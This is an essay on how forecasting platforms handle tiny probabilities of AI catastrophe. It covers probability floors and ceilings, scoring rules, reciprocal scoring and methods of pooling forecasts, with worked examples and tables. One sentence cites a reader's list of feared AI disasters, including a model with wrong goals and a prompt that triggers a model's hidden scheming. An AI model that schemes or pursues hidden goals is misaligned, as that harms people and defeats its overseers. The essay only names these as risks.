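# How forecasting systems should report tiny probabilities of AI catastrophe

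## What a limit on stated probabilities does to an expected-value estimate

A forecasting system collects probabilities of future events and publishes them, usually after combining many into one. Some systems are websites where volunteers enter a percentage and are scored once the outcome is known. Others are prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, or tournaments that researchers run over a few months. AI models now forecast as well. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) says that such systems have supplied probabilities on subjects including nuclear war, the coronavirus pandemic, elections, AI progress and global catastrophic risk, and that these probabilities are meant to influence real decisions. The paper quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a pioneer of the field, who wanted forecasts "on the desks of decision makers,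 including the president of the United States".

People ask forecasting systems how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Individual answers range from far below 1% to nearly 100%, but many systems cannot record the two ends of that range. The lowest probability a system lets anyone state is its floor, and the highest is its ceiling. Metaculus, for example, sets them at 0.1% and 99.9% for yes-or-no questions. Such limits hardly matter for an election, but they can change an expected-value estimate for a risk to billions of people by a factor of a thousand or more.

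### The basic terms

A credence is the probability a forecaster actually believes, and a report is the probability the forecaster enters. The two differ when the forecaster adjusts the number for an audience or when the system cannot accept the credence.

Odds express a probability p as the ratio p/(1−p), so 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero at 50% and changes by the same amount with every tenfold change in the odds. In base 10, the log-odds are about −2 for 1%, −3 for 0.1% and −6 for one in a million. On this scale, 0.1% is about as far from one in a million as it is from 50%. In percentage points, it is less than 0.1 from one in a million and 49.9 from 50%.

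Log-odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Someone who starts at even odds and learns three independent facts, each ten times more likely if the event won't happen, ends at odds of 1 to 1,000, or just under 0.1%. Three more such facts would lower the probability to about one in a million, but a system with a floor of 0.1% would still report 0.1%.

Expected value is each possible outcome's probability times its value, summed over all outcomes. Writers on catastrophe use the same multiplication. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* defines the risk from a threat as its probability times its expected severity.

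Severity depends on which event the question describes. The Forecasting Research Institute defines an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is at least 800 million people at today's population. It defines AI extinction as AI wiping out humanity or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament in which the institute put such questions to specialists and to "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-run questions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the medians from 2022. For the period to 2030, the median superforecaster put AI catastrophe at 0.01% and AI extinction at 0.0001%, or one in a million. The median AI expert put extinction at 0.02%. A floor of 0.1% would have raised all three of these forecasts.

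It is unclear whether anyone can tell a one-in-a-million probability from a one-in-a-thousand probability. Researchers judge forecasters by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% happen about one time in ten. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a language model to be calibrated across all the questions it answers, which is a demanding standard when the probabilities are small. A forecaster who is right to give 0.1% to each of a thousand unrelated events still has about a 37% chance of seeing none of them happen, so a thousand non-events are weak evidence about whether 0.1% was right or far too high. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute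 called the forecasting of low probabilities "very little studied".

### The same belief, a thousand times the deaths

Suppose extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and we count only those deaths. If a forecaster thinks the probability is one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. But if the website doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1%, the forecaster enters 0.1%, and anyone who multiplies that by 8 billion gets 8 million. The limit alone has increased the estimate by a factor of 1,000.

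| Probability of extinction | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) | Expected deaths among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | +3 | 7.992 billion |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 4 billion |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2 | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3 | 8 million |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4 | 800,000 |
| One in a million | 1 to 999,999 | −6 | 8,000 |

A floor f on stated probabilities multiplies the expected-loss estimate of anyone with a lower credence p by f/p. This factor has no upper limit, because p can be arbitrarily small. With a floor of one in a thousand and a credence of one in a billion, it is a million. The factor does not depend on the stakes, but the absolute error does. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the two estimates differ by just under 8 million expected deaths. For someone who also counts future generations, the loss is many times larger, and the difference grows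 in proportion.

An error of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose a funder must choose between a safety program that would remove a tenth of the extinction risk and a health program that is certain to save 10,000 lives for the same money. If the extinction risk is 0.1%, the safety program saves 800,000 lives in expectation, 80 times as many as the health program. If the risk is one in a million, the safety program saves only 800 in expectation, and the health program saves more than 12 times as many.

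In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses US policymakers' figure of about $10 million per life to infer that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In proportion, avoiding a 0.1% risk is worth $10,000, and avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth $10. In Jones's fuller model, most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. His starting point is that many experts put the risk over the next decade at 0.3% or more. A reader who accepts the method but puts the risk at one in a million would arrive at a very different budget, and a floor of 0.1% would exclude that reader's estimate from the calculation.

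A floor also erases differences between risks. Suppose one person held both of the superforecasters' medians for 2030, 0.01% for catastrophe and 0.0001% for extinction. That leaves a 0.0099% chance of a catastrophe that stops short of extinction. At 800 million deaths or more, such a catastrophe accounts for at least 79,200 expected deaths, against 8,000 for extinction. With a floor at 0.1%, the same person would report 0.1% for both events. A reader who subtracted one report from the other would find no chance of a catastrophe with survivors and would attribute every expected death to extinction, although by the person's own credences more than nine-tenths of expected deaths come from catastrophes with survivors. The floor would also erase the disagreement between superforecasters and experts about extinction by 2030, which is a factor of 200.

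### Adding up scenarios and years

The inflation grows when a question is split into more scenarios. Forty mutually exclusive scenarios at one in a million each total 0.004%, but with a floor of 0.1% they total 4%. The total therefore depends on how finely the questionnaire divides the subject. With more than a thousand scenarios, it would exceed 100%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. Forcing the answers to sum to 100% only moves the error to the likely outcome. A hundred unlikely scenarios at 0.1% each leave at most 90% for an outcome that the forecaster considers almost certain.

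People can set a floor on their own probabilities without any software. A reader commenting on *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, described being reluctant to assign zero to any particular AI disaster: an agent that training has left with the wrong goal, a person who deliberately builds a destructive system, or a prompt that triggers a model's hidden scheming. These probabilities added up to a low but real probability of doom. The reader then wondered whether the numbers rested on good arguments about each scenario or only on the reluctance to write zero. A floor built into a forecasting system stops everyone from entering zero, including people who don't share that reluctance.

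Splitting a question into shorter periods has a similar effect. A constant annual risk of 0.1% becomes 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, over a century and 63% over a thousand years. An annual risk of one in a million comes to only 0.01% over a century. A forecaster who believes the risk for the whole century is 0.1% would need to enter about 0.001% for each year, but the system will not accept a number below 0.1%. Entering 0.1% for each year implies about 760 million expected deaths over the century, compared with 8 million if the forecaster answers a single question about the whole century.

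### What a ceiling does

On a yes-or-no question, a floor on the probability of one answer also caps the probability of the other. A system that caps the probability of doom at 99.9% can't report less than a 0.1% chance of survival. Most forecasters will never notice the cap, but it matters as much to someone who thinks doom nearly certain as the floor does to a skeptic. If that person's credence in extinction is 99.9999%, they expect 8,000 of 8 billion people to survive on average, but the highest probability they can report implies 8 million.

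The cap can also hide progress. Suppose a project would raise the chance of survival from one in a million to one in ten thousand. In expectation it would save 792,000 lives, and on the log-odds scale it would cover about the same distance as a rise from 1% to 50%. The pessimist's credence in doom would fall from 99.9999% to 99.99%, but the reported figure would be 99.9% both before and after the project, so anyone comparing the two reports would conclude that the project had achieved nothing.

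### Belief, report and decision

People arguing about a figure such as 0.1% often confuse three questions: what the forecaster believes, what the system lets the forecaster report, and what a decision-maker should do with the number.

Suppose a website shows a 0.1% probability of AI extinction by 2030. The forecaster may have weighed the evidence and settled on 0.1%, or may believe the probability is one in a billion and have entered the lowest value the slider allows. In the second case, the entry is a censored report, meaning "0.1% or less" with no indication of how much less. The display looks the same in both cases, but multiplying it by 8 billion to estimate expected deaths is sound only if the forecaster meant 0.1%.

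How to act on a small probability is a separate question from how to report it. Some philosophers defend a discounting threshold, a probability below which a decision-maker may treat an outcome as impossible. A forecaster can accept such a threshold and still honestly report one in a million. Thinking that a remote risk deserves attention is also no reason to report a higher probability than one believes.

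The participants in the 2022 tournament treated a risk's probability and its priority as separate questions. Hadshar recounts that the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38%. But when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. When the organizers asked instead about $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on any of these risks, superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that forecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin. If so, AI's large share in the first question partly reflected what others already spend, though a reader might attribute it to the probability.

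Officials who judge success by the harm avoided also need to know how much a given measure would reduce the death toll, and even a precise probability of the disaster does not provide that. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* describes an event at which the disaster-management specialist Juliette Kayyem proposed this standard, under which it is a success if 4,000 people die in a disaster that could have killed 100,000.

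### Why systems have floors

The broadest of the reasons designers can give for a limit is humility. A forecaster can misread a question, overlook a route to the event or reason badly, and a report of one in a million leaves almost no room for such mistakes. The From the New World essay objects to an intuitive minimum of 1% or even 5% for unprecedented disasters, pointing out that 20 heads in a row has a probability below one in a million. It also records a reply from members of the effective altruism movement, including the AI researcher Neel Nanda, that however large the system in question, a person's thinking about it is a small system and can fail far more often than one time in a million.

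Typing errors are a more mundane reason for a limit. Someone who means 5% but thinks the box takes a probability between 0 and 1 will type 0.05, and the website will record it as 0.05%. A floor of 0.1% catches the error or at least makes it smaller.

The remaining reason is how platforms grade forecasts. Many use the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who says 0% for an event that then occurs scores minus infinity, and no number of later successes can raise the average. A limit on stated probabilities keeps this penalty finite. On Metaculus' main scale, where a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and a perfect one earns 100, the worst possible score on a yes-or-no question is −897, according to the platform's *Scores FAQ*.

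## Theory: what scoring rules reward when probabilities are near zero

A floor of 0.1% loses more information if forecasters would choose smaller numbers carefully, and the scoring rule affects how much incentive they have to do so. Under the common rules, a forecaster who believes the probability is one in a million gets a better expected score by reporting that than by carelessly reporting one in a thousand, but the difference is tiny.

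### Why the Brier and log scores reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability p gets their best expected score by reporting p, and strictly proper if every other report q has a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives short proofs.

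The Brier score is the squared distance between the report and the outcome, which is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Lower is better. The forecaster expects an average of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the forecaster's report. The term before it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the best expected score, and misreporting worsens it by (q − p)². Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, points out that the Brier score therefore treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike.

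The log score is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. The forecaster expects p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). The slope of this expression as q changes is (p − q)/(q(1 − q)), which is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it. The expected score therefore peaks at q = p. Misreporting costs

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

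Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average amount by which an honest report would outscore the one the forecaster gave, if events happen as often as the forecaster believes.

### What an error near zero costs

Suppose a forecaster believes a probability is 0.001% but reports 0.1%, which is a hundred times too high. The Brier loss is 0.00099², or about 0.000001. The loss is the same for a forecaster who believes 0.1% and reports 0.001%. Under the log score, the loss is about 0.0009 for the overstatement and about 0.0036 for the understatement, nearly four times as much.

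| Credence | Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.000001 | 0.0036 |
| One in a billion | One in a million | One trillionth | 0.000001 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The log score penalizes understatement more heavily because it depends on ratios of probabilities. A forecaster who overstates a tiny probability loses a little whenever the event doesn't happen, which is almost always, but the average loss can never be much more than the reported probability. Understating it gains a little in those same cases but brings a heavy loss if the event happens, and that loss grows without limit as the report approaches zero. Understatement is worse even when the two errors are equal in percentage points. For example, if the credence is 0.1%, a report of 0.05% has about twice the expected loss of a report of 0.15%.

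The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. As Serafini and colleagues note, it therefore gives a better expected score to a forecast of exactly zero than to any forecast more than double the true probability. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who says zero will, on average, beat one who says 0.3%. Under the log score, the forecaster who says zero has an expected score of minus infinity.

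Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend log scores for tournaments on threats to humanity for this reason. They also describe a proposal to penalize understatement far more heavily than overstatement, because missing a real threat is the worse mistake. They reject it because the rule would no longer be proper, which would confuse forecasters and, in their view, damage the field's credibility. Policymakers can instead give extra weight to missed threats when they act on honest forecasts. The log score is also asymmetric, but it remains proper because the honest report still has the best expected score.

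Both incentives are weak compared with the work of finding the right order of magnitude. If a platform pays $100 per unit of score, a forecaster who says 0.1% when the right probability is 0.001% loses an average of about nine cents under the log score and a hundredth of a cent under the Brier score. Even if an hour of research would correct the error, the platform would have to pay about $53,000 per unit of log score, or $51 million per unit of Brier score, to make that hour worth $50. An hour would rarely be enough to settle whether a novel risk is nearer one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. Luck on ordinary questions also affects scores far more than this error does. For someone who says 60%, the log score is 0.4 higher if the event happens than if it doesn't, which is more than 400 times the average loss from the overstatement.

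Forecasters may even do better by skipping such questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* considers a forecaster graded on the average margin by which they beat the crowd's Brier score. If the crowd says 5% and the forecaster knows the event won't happen, reporting 0% gains only a small fraction of the 0.05 by which good forecasters typically win, so answering correctly lowers their average. If the crowd already says 0.1%, the forecaster can gain almost nothing. AI models face the same weak incentive when developers train them on these scores.

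### The best report under a floor

Under both scores, expected loss grows as the report moves further from the forecaster's credence. If the floor is above that credence, the floor is therefore the permitted report with the lowest expected loss. Forecasters who believe the probability is 0.05%, one in a million, or zero will all enter 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus allows. Readers should interpret a forecast of 0.1% there as "0.1% or less".

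The floor barely lowers forecasters' own scores. With a floor of 0.1%, even someone certain that the event won't happen loses only about 0.001 of log score on the question, or 0.14 points on Metaculus' main scale.

The log score's unlimited penalty for a 0% forecast of an event that happens is a good reason to forbid zero, but a much weaker reason to set the minimum at 0.1%, because logarithms grow slowly. Lowering the minimum a thousandfold, to one in a million, would only about double Metaculus' worst penalty, from −897 points to −1,893.

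A floor on reported probabilities can also improve the scores of overconfident forecasters, but only if they are very overconfident. Suppose that events to which forecasters give one in a million actually happen once in 10,000 times. These forecasters are wrong by a factor of 100. Their average log score is still better than if a floor had forced them to say 0.1%, because 0.1% is too high by a factor of ten and would slightly worsen their score on nearly every question. The floor improves their average only if the events happen more often than about once in 6,900 times. We would need forecasters' track records to know whether events they call "one in a million" happen that often.

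A platform could also accept any probability but cap the penalty by scoring every entry below 0.1% as if it were 0.1%. A forecaster who believes the probability is one in a million would then get the same score for reporting that as for reporting 0.1%. The score wouldn't reward the extra precision, but the ordinary log score barely rewards it either.

### How many observations it takes

Scores can show which of two forecasters is better only if there are enough outcomes to grade. Seismologists have trouble getting enough outcomes even for routine forecasts. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which runs forecasting experiments around the world, divides a region into small cells and compares the probabilities, most of them tiny, that rival models assign to an earthquake in each cell.

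Serafini and colleagues calculated how well different scores can distinguish two such models. In their simplest case, one model gives every cell a probability of 0.1% and the other gives a third of that. They chose 0.1% because it was close to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck in 2009. With 10,000 cells, the first model predicts ten cells with earthquakes and the second predicts three or four. They then computed a 95% confidence interval for the difference in average score and ranked one model above the other only if the interval excluded zero.

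Usually neither score picked a model, and they almost never picked the wrong one. When the true probability was 0.1%, the log score picked the right model 30% of the time and the Brier score 21%. When the true probability was the lower figure, each score picked the right model about 15% of the time. The log score did better in the first case because it favored the higher forecast once 12 cells had earthquakes, while the Brier score did so only at 13.

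The study doesn't give the number of cells needed, but its method can be applied to larger samples. An 80% chance of a correct verdict takes very roughly 40,000 to 60,000 cells with either score, depending on which model is right. The log score needs fewer cells than the Brier score when the higher forecast is correct, and more when the lower one is. The chance of a correct verdict depends on the expected number of earthquakes, so separating one in a million from one in three million would take about a thousand times as many cells.

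A bigger gap between forecasts is easier to detect. If one forecast is 0.1% and the other is one in a million, about 3,000 independent questions with no events would cast doubt on the 0.1% forecast at the usual 5% significance level. Seismologists can collect that many cases from one map, but nobody has thousands of independent questions about AI wiping out humanity. Questions about different years or different routes to the same disaster are far from independent.

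### Why grading only the disasters rewards alarm

The public rarely judges forecasts when nothing happens. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, Italian prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the city. A court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter in 2012 and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's conviction, with a sentence by then reduced to two years. A forecast of 0.1% looks terrible after an earthquake, but it may well have been accurate, and a single earthquake can't prove otherwise.

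*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains what happens when people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe. If a yes-or-no question is scored only when the event occurs, a reported probability q always gets a log score of ln q, so the best report is 100% whatever the forecaster believes. The same practice gives habitual pessimists a reputation for foresight, and the paper lists admiring headlines about economists who had foreseen the 2008 financial crisis.

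To show the effect for continuous quantities, such as rainfall or growth, the researchers simulated 10,000 observations and three forecasters. A perfect forecaster knew everything knowable about each observation, a second knew only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" added a large constant to the perfect forecast. Across all the observations, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. When the researchers kept only the largest 5% of observations, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The order also reversed when they scored full probability distributions with the log score. The effect fades when events are highly predictable, because a good forecaster then predicts most of the extremes, but few people would claim that AI catastrophe is highly predictable.

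Choosing cases by forecast instead of by outcome lets forecasters manipulate the comparison in other ways. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall systems only when at least one of them forecasts 20 mm or more. The team behind the second system sees the first system's forecast before issuing its own. It can forecast 20 mm whenever it expects that to score better than the first system's forecast, so it adds only cases it expects to win. If the agency counts only cases in which the first system forecasts 20 mm or more, that system's developers can forecast 19.9 mm to keep a case out of the comparison.

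Both papers describe scores that put more weight on extremes and still reward honesty. They do this by also scoring the cases where nothing extreme happens. In one version that Lerch and colleagues test, when an observation falls outside the extreme range, the forecaster still earns credit for the probability they gave to that outcome. The perfect forecaster then ranks first again. On a yes-or-no question, this version reduces to the ordinary log score applied to every case. The ordinary score may be enough for continuous quantities too, since in some of the simulations it separated good from bad forecasts of extremes better than the weighted scores did.

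### How prizes for rank distort reports

A proper score rewards honesty only if forecasters want the highest expected score. Many instead want to win a prize or top a leaderboard, which requires beating other forecasters.

When only first place wins a prize, competition tends to push reports of tiny probabilities down. Suppose two forecasters are tied before the last question and both believe the probability is 0.1%. If one reports 0.1% and the other reports 0.05%, the second scores slightly better if the event doesn't happen. If their shared belief is right, the second forecaster has a 99.9% chance of winning, because even a tiny lead is enough. A forecaster who is far behind has the opposite incentive. They can win only if something unlikely happens, so they may as well report a high probability of disaster.

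Serafini and colleagues found that a score seismologists had used in real experiments can reward forecasts below the true probability. The parimutuel gambling score treats each model's forecast as a bet on whether an earthquake will occur in each cell, and it moves money to the models that put more probability on the actual outcome from those that put less. With three or more models the score is improper. If the other models' forecasts are too high on average, a forecast below the true probability has a higher expected score than the true probability itself. A variant that compares each model with a fixed reference did even worse. In one example, the true probability was 0.1% and the reference was five times too high. The score never favored the true probability over a forecast of a third of that, but it favored the lower forecast a third of the time.

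*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* simulated tournaments in which a perfect forecaster competed against 30 other players on five questions about continuous quantities. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting the forecast on one question, and 17.3% when distorting two. Once there were about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped less because skill counted for more. But nearly all questions about remote risks resolve the same way, so adding more of them does little to separate skill from luck.

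The same paper found a flaw in the scoring rule that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used in 2021. The site averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed and the first few days made up the whole average; otherwise, those days counted for very little. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 74% during those two weeks. Similarly, someone who gives 0.1% to an event that could happen only on the first day of a two-year question gets the best expected score by reporting 42% that day. The paper suggests that if a question about nuclear war had opened at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, the rule might have distorted forecasts just when accurate probabilities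 were most valuable.

### Questions that no one can collect on

If AI kills everyone, no one will be left to reward the forecasters who predicted it, so they have reason to care only about their score if extinction doesn't happen. Their expected log score is then (1 − p) ln(1 − q), where p is the probability they believe and q is the one they report. This gets worse as q rises, whatever p is, so the lowest permitted report is always best, even for someone who believes extinction is 90% likely. The same is true of the Brier score. This is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma, because forecasts are graded only when the disaster doesn't happen.

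A catastrophe that leaves survivors distorts reports less than extinction does, because the forecaster might still be paid afterward. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 1% but sees only a one-in-ten chance that, if the catastrophe occurs, they will survive and the platform will still pay. Under the log score, they maximize their expected score by reporting about 0.1%. For small risks, the optimal report is roughly the forecaster's credence multiplied by their chance of being paid if the catastrophe occurs.

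Long time horizons weaken even the incentive to report a low probability. A question about extinction by 2100 will resolve after many of today's forecasters have died, so they may never be rewarded for a low forecast either. Plenty of people would still answer honestly out of curiosity, pride or concern, but the score gives them no reason to, and nobody can use it later to tell who took the question seriously.

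### Reciprocal scoring

One response is to grade forecasters against each other instead of against the event. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying people to predict what another group of forecasters will say. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used the method for its long-run questions. It works like this:

1. The organizers recruit forecasters with strong records on questions that have already resolved.
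2. They assign these people at random to two teams that cannot communicate.
3. Members of each team research the question, discuss it among themselves and submit their own forecasts.
4. Each member also predicts the median forecast of the other team.
5. The organizers compare the predictions with the actual medians and pay more to the members who came closer. They can do this within days, even if the question is about 2100.

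Game theory gives a reason to expect honest effort. In the 2022 report, Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three will do the serious modeling, and expects anyone who does it to reach the same answer, the only way to match is to do it too. To make that expectation believable, the report recommends that organizers choose people who value their reputations, keep the teams anonymous to each other, and watch the discussions for laziness or collusion.

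The main experimental evidence is encouraging but narrow. In the first of two studies in the 2021 paper, the researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper score based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This shows that predicting other people can make forecasters think as carefully as predicting events does, at least over short periods. It can't show that the method gives accurate probabilities of extinction, because the comparison needs questions whose answers become known.

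The obvious weakness is that the two groups can make the same mistake. If both underestimate AI, each member scores best by predicting the other team's underestimate. A member who notices the error has a reason not to correct it, because doing so would move their prediction away from the other team's median. Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams doesn't guarantee truth and may reflect "shared misconceptions". They consider the problem worst for questions about what a policy would have achieved, which no later event can settle.

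They reply that reciprocal scores should supplement ordinary ones, and that results should determine how much to trust the reciprocal scores. Organizers would pair long-run questions with related short-run questions that resolve, and check whether the people who predict other forecasters well also predict events well. Teams would also try to change each other's minds, and get credit only for arguments that make the other side's forecasts more accurate. Large teams make private knowledge rare. Suppose a forecaster finds an important article in an obscure language and thinks each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should assume that the other team knows about it.

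That calculation works only if the 50 people search independently. Forecasters who come from the same tournaments and trust the same sources don't, so they will tend to overlook the same things. Short-run questions can expose some common mistakes, such as underestimating how fast AI improves, but not a mistake about extinction that has no observable effect in the next few years. The 2022 report says that nobody yet knows how quickly the link between short-run and long-run accuracy fades.

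Reciprocal scoring also barely penalizes errors when probabilities are tiny. In the report's formal model, a forecaster's reward falls with the square of the distance from the other forecasts. If organizers apply that rule to probabilities, someone who predicts 0.1% when the other team's median is one in a million loses only about 0.000001, as under the Brier score. Measuring the distance in log-odds would penalize a thousandfold error heavily. Even then, if the entry form sets a minimum probability, two teams that both believe the risk is far below it will enter the same number and appear to agree perfectly.

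## Theory and tests: combining forecasts and making them more extreme

After a forecasting system collects honest reports, it has to combine them into one number, which statisticians call pooling. The choice of pooling rule can change a small probability as much as a floor does. Some systems then extremize the pooled number, which usually means moving it closer to 0% or 100%, and this can change a small probability far more.

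### Three pooling rules

Suppose three people put the probability of AI extinction at 10%, 1% and one in a million. The arithmetic mean of their reports is 3.67% and the median is 1%. Another common rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives 0.10%. To calculate it, an analyst converts each report to odds, multiplies them, takes the cube root because there are three reports, and converts the result back to a probability. Among 8 billion people, the arithmetic mean implies about 293 million expected deaths and the geometric mean of odds about 8 million.

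The rules differ most in how much the lowest report matters:

| Third report | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.70% | 1% | 1.03% |
| One in a million | 3.67% | 1% | 0.10% |
| One in a billion | 3.67% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Zero | 3.67% | 1% | 0 |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes from the top row to the bottom, because the mean of three reports is always at least a third of the highest. The geometric mean falls about tenfold each time the third report falls a thousandfold. A floor of 0.1% would therefore raise the geometric mean from 0.10% to 1.03% while leaving the other two almost where they were.

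Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates the appeal of the geometric mean with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, gives that bed 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. A second expert looks under the second bed, also sees nothing, and assigns probabilities the same way. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the average of the two experts' probabilities for that bed is only 49.98%. The geometric mean, rescaled so that the three beds add up to 100%, gives it 94.6%.

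Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging log-odds. Neyman interprets the result as the forecast of a hypothetical expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of everyone's evidence.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that averaging log-odds breaks the addition law of probability. In its example, three experts forecast three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert assigns 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log-odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling would correct the total, but the pooled probability of one outcome would then depend on how the question divides up the others.

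With rare events the discrepancy can be much larger than 2.5 points in 100. Suppose two forecasters consider two mutually exclusive routes to an AI catastrophe. One gives the first route 1% and the second 0.01%, and the other gives the reverse, so both think the total risk is 1.01%. If an analyst takes the geometric mean for each route and adds the two results, the total is 0.2%. Splitting a question into scenarios can therefore shrink the total under geometric pooling when forecasters agree on the total risk but disagree about which route it will come from, whereas it inflates the total when there is a floor, as we saw earlier.

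The better rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of the three forecasters in the first example has the right model of AI and nobody can tell which one, the arithmetic mean is correct. A one-in-three chance that 10% is the right number adds 3.3 percentage points to the mean, however confident the skeptic is. If the forecasters share a rough model but have different evidence, it makes more sense to combine the evidence, and log-odds are the natural scale for that. People who disagree about AI extinction seem to differ in both their models and their evidence.

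### What to do about a report of zero

Neyman's definition of the geometric rule requires every probability to be above zero. A single report of zero makes the pooled forecast zero, even if a thousand other people report 50%. If one person reports 0% and another reports 100%, the pooled forecast is undefined.

The usual remedy is to replace each zero with a small positive number before pooling. In effect, the analyst sets a floor after the forecasts are made, and the choice of floor can greatly change the result. In the table above, replacing the zero with 0.1% gives a pooled forecast of 1.03%, and replacing it with one in a billion gives 0.01%.

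In a large group, the value used to replace a single zero has little effect on the pooled odds. Among 100 forecasters, lowering the replacement from 0.1% to one in a million lowers the pooled odds by only about 7%. But if 30 of the 100 entered zero, the same change lowers the pooled odds by a factor of eight. An analyst with many zeros could use the median, which needs no replacement, although it will also be zero if more than half the group entered zero. Whatever the method, someone has to decide what the zeros meant, because a person who types 0 may be certain the event won't happen or may just think the probability is too small to bother writing as a decimal.

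### Two reasons to push a pooled forecast outward

Pooled forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. Events that a crowd gives a 20% chance tend to happen less often than that, and events it gives an 80% chance tend to happen more often. Baron and colleagues (2014) attribute this to two separate mechanisms in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*.

One distortion comes from the ends of the probability scale. A forecaster whose best estimate is 0.1% can err upward by many percentage points but downward by only a tenth of a point, so random errors pull the average toward the middle. Suppose half of a group reports 1% and the other half 0.01%, each a factor of ten away from the right answer of 0.1%. Their arithmetic mean is 0.505%, about five times too high, while the geometric mean of their odds is almost exactly 0.1%. Baron and colleagues say that the median avoids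 this distortion, and that the mean of log-odds arguably does too.

The other mechanism affects all three rules. Each forecaster has only part of the available evidence and, knowing this, gives a probability closer to the middle than someone with all of it would. If many people lean the same way for different reasons, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one person's does.

Neyman illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads could equally well be anything from 0% to 100%. Two experts estimate the chance that it will land heads tomorrow. Each has seen one flip land heads, so each raises their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. But if they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, so the right pooled forecast is 3/4.

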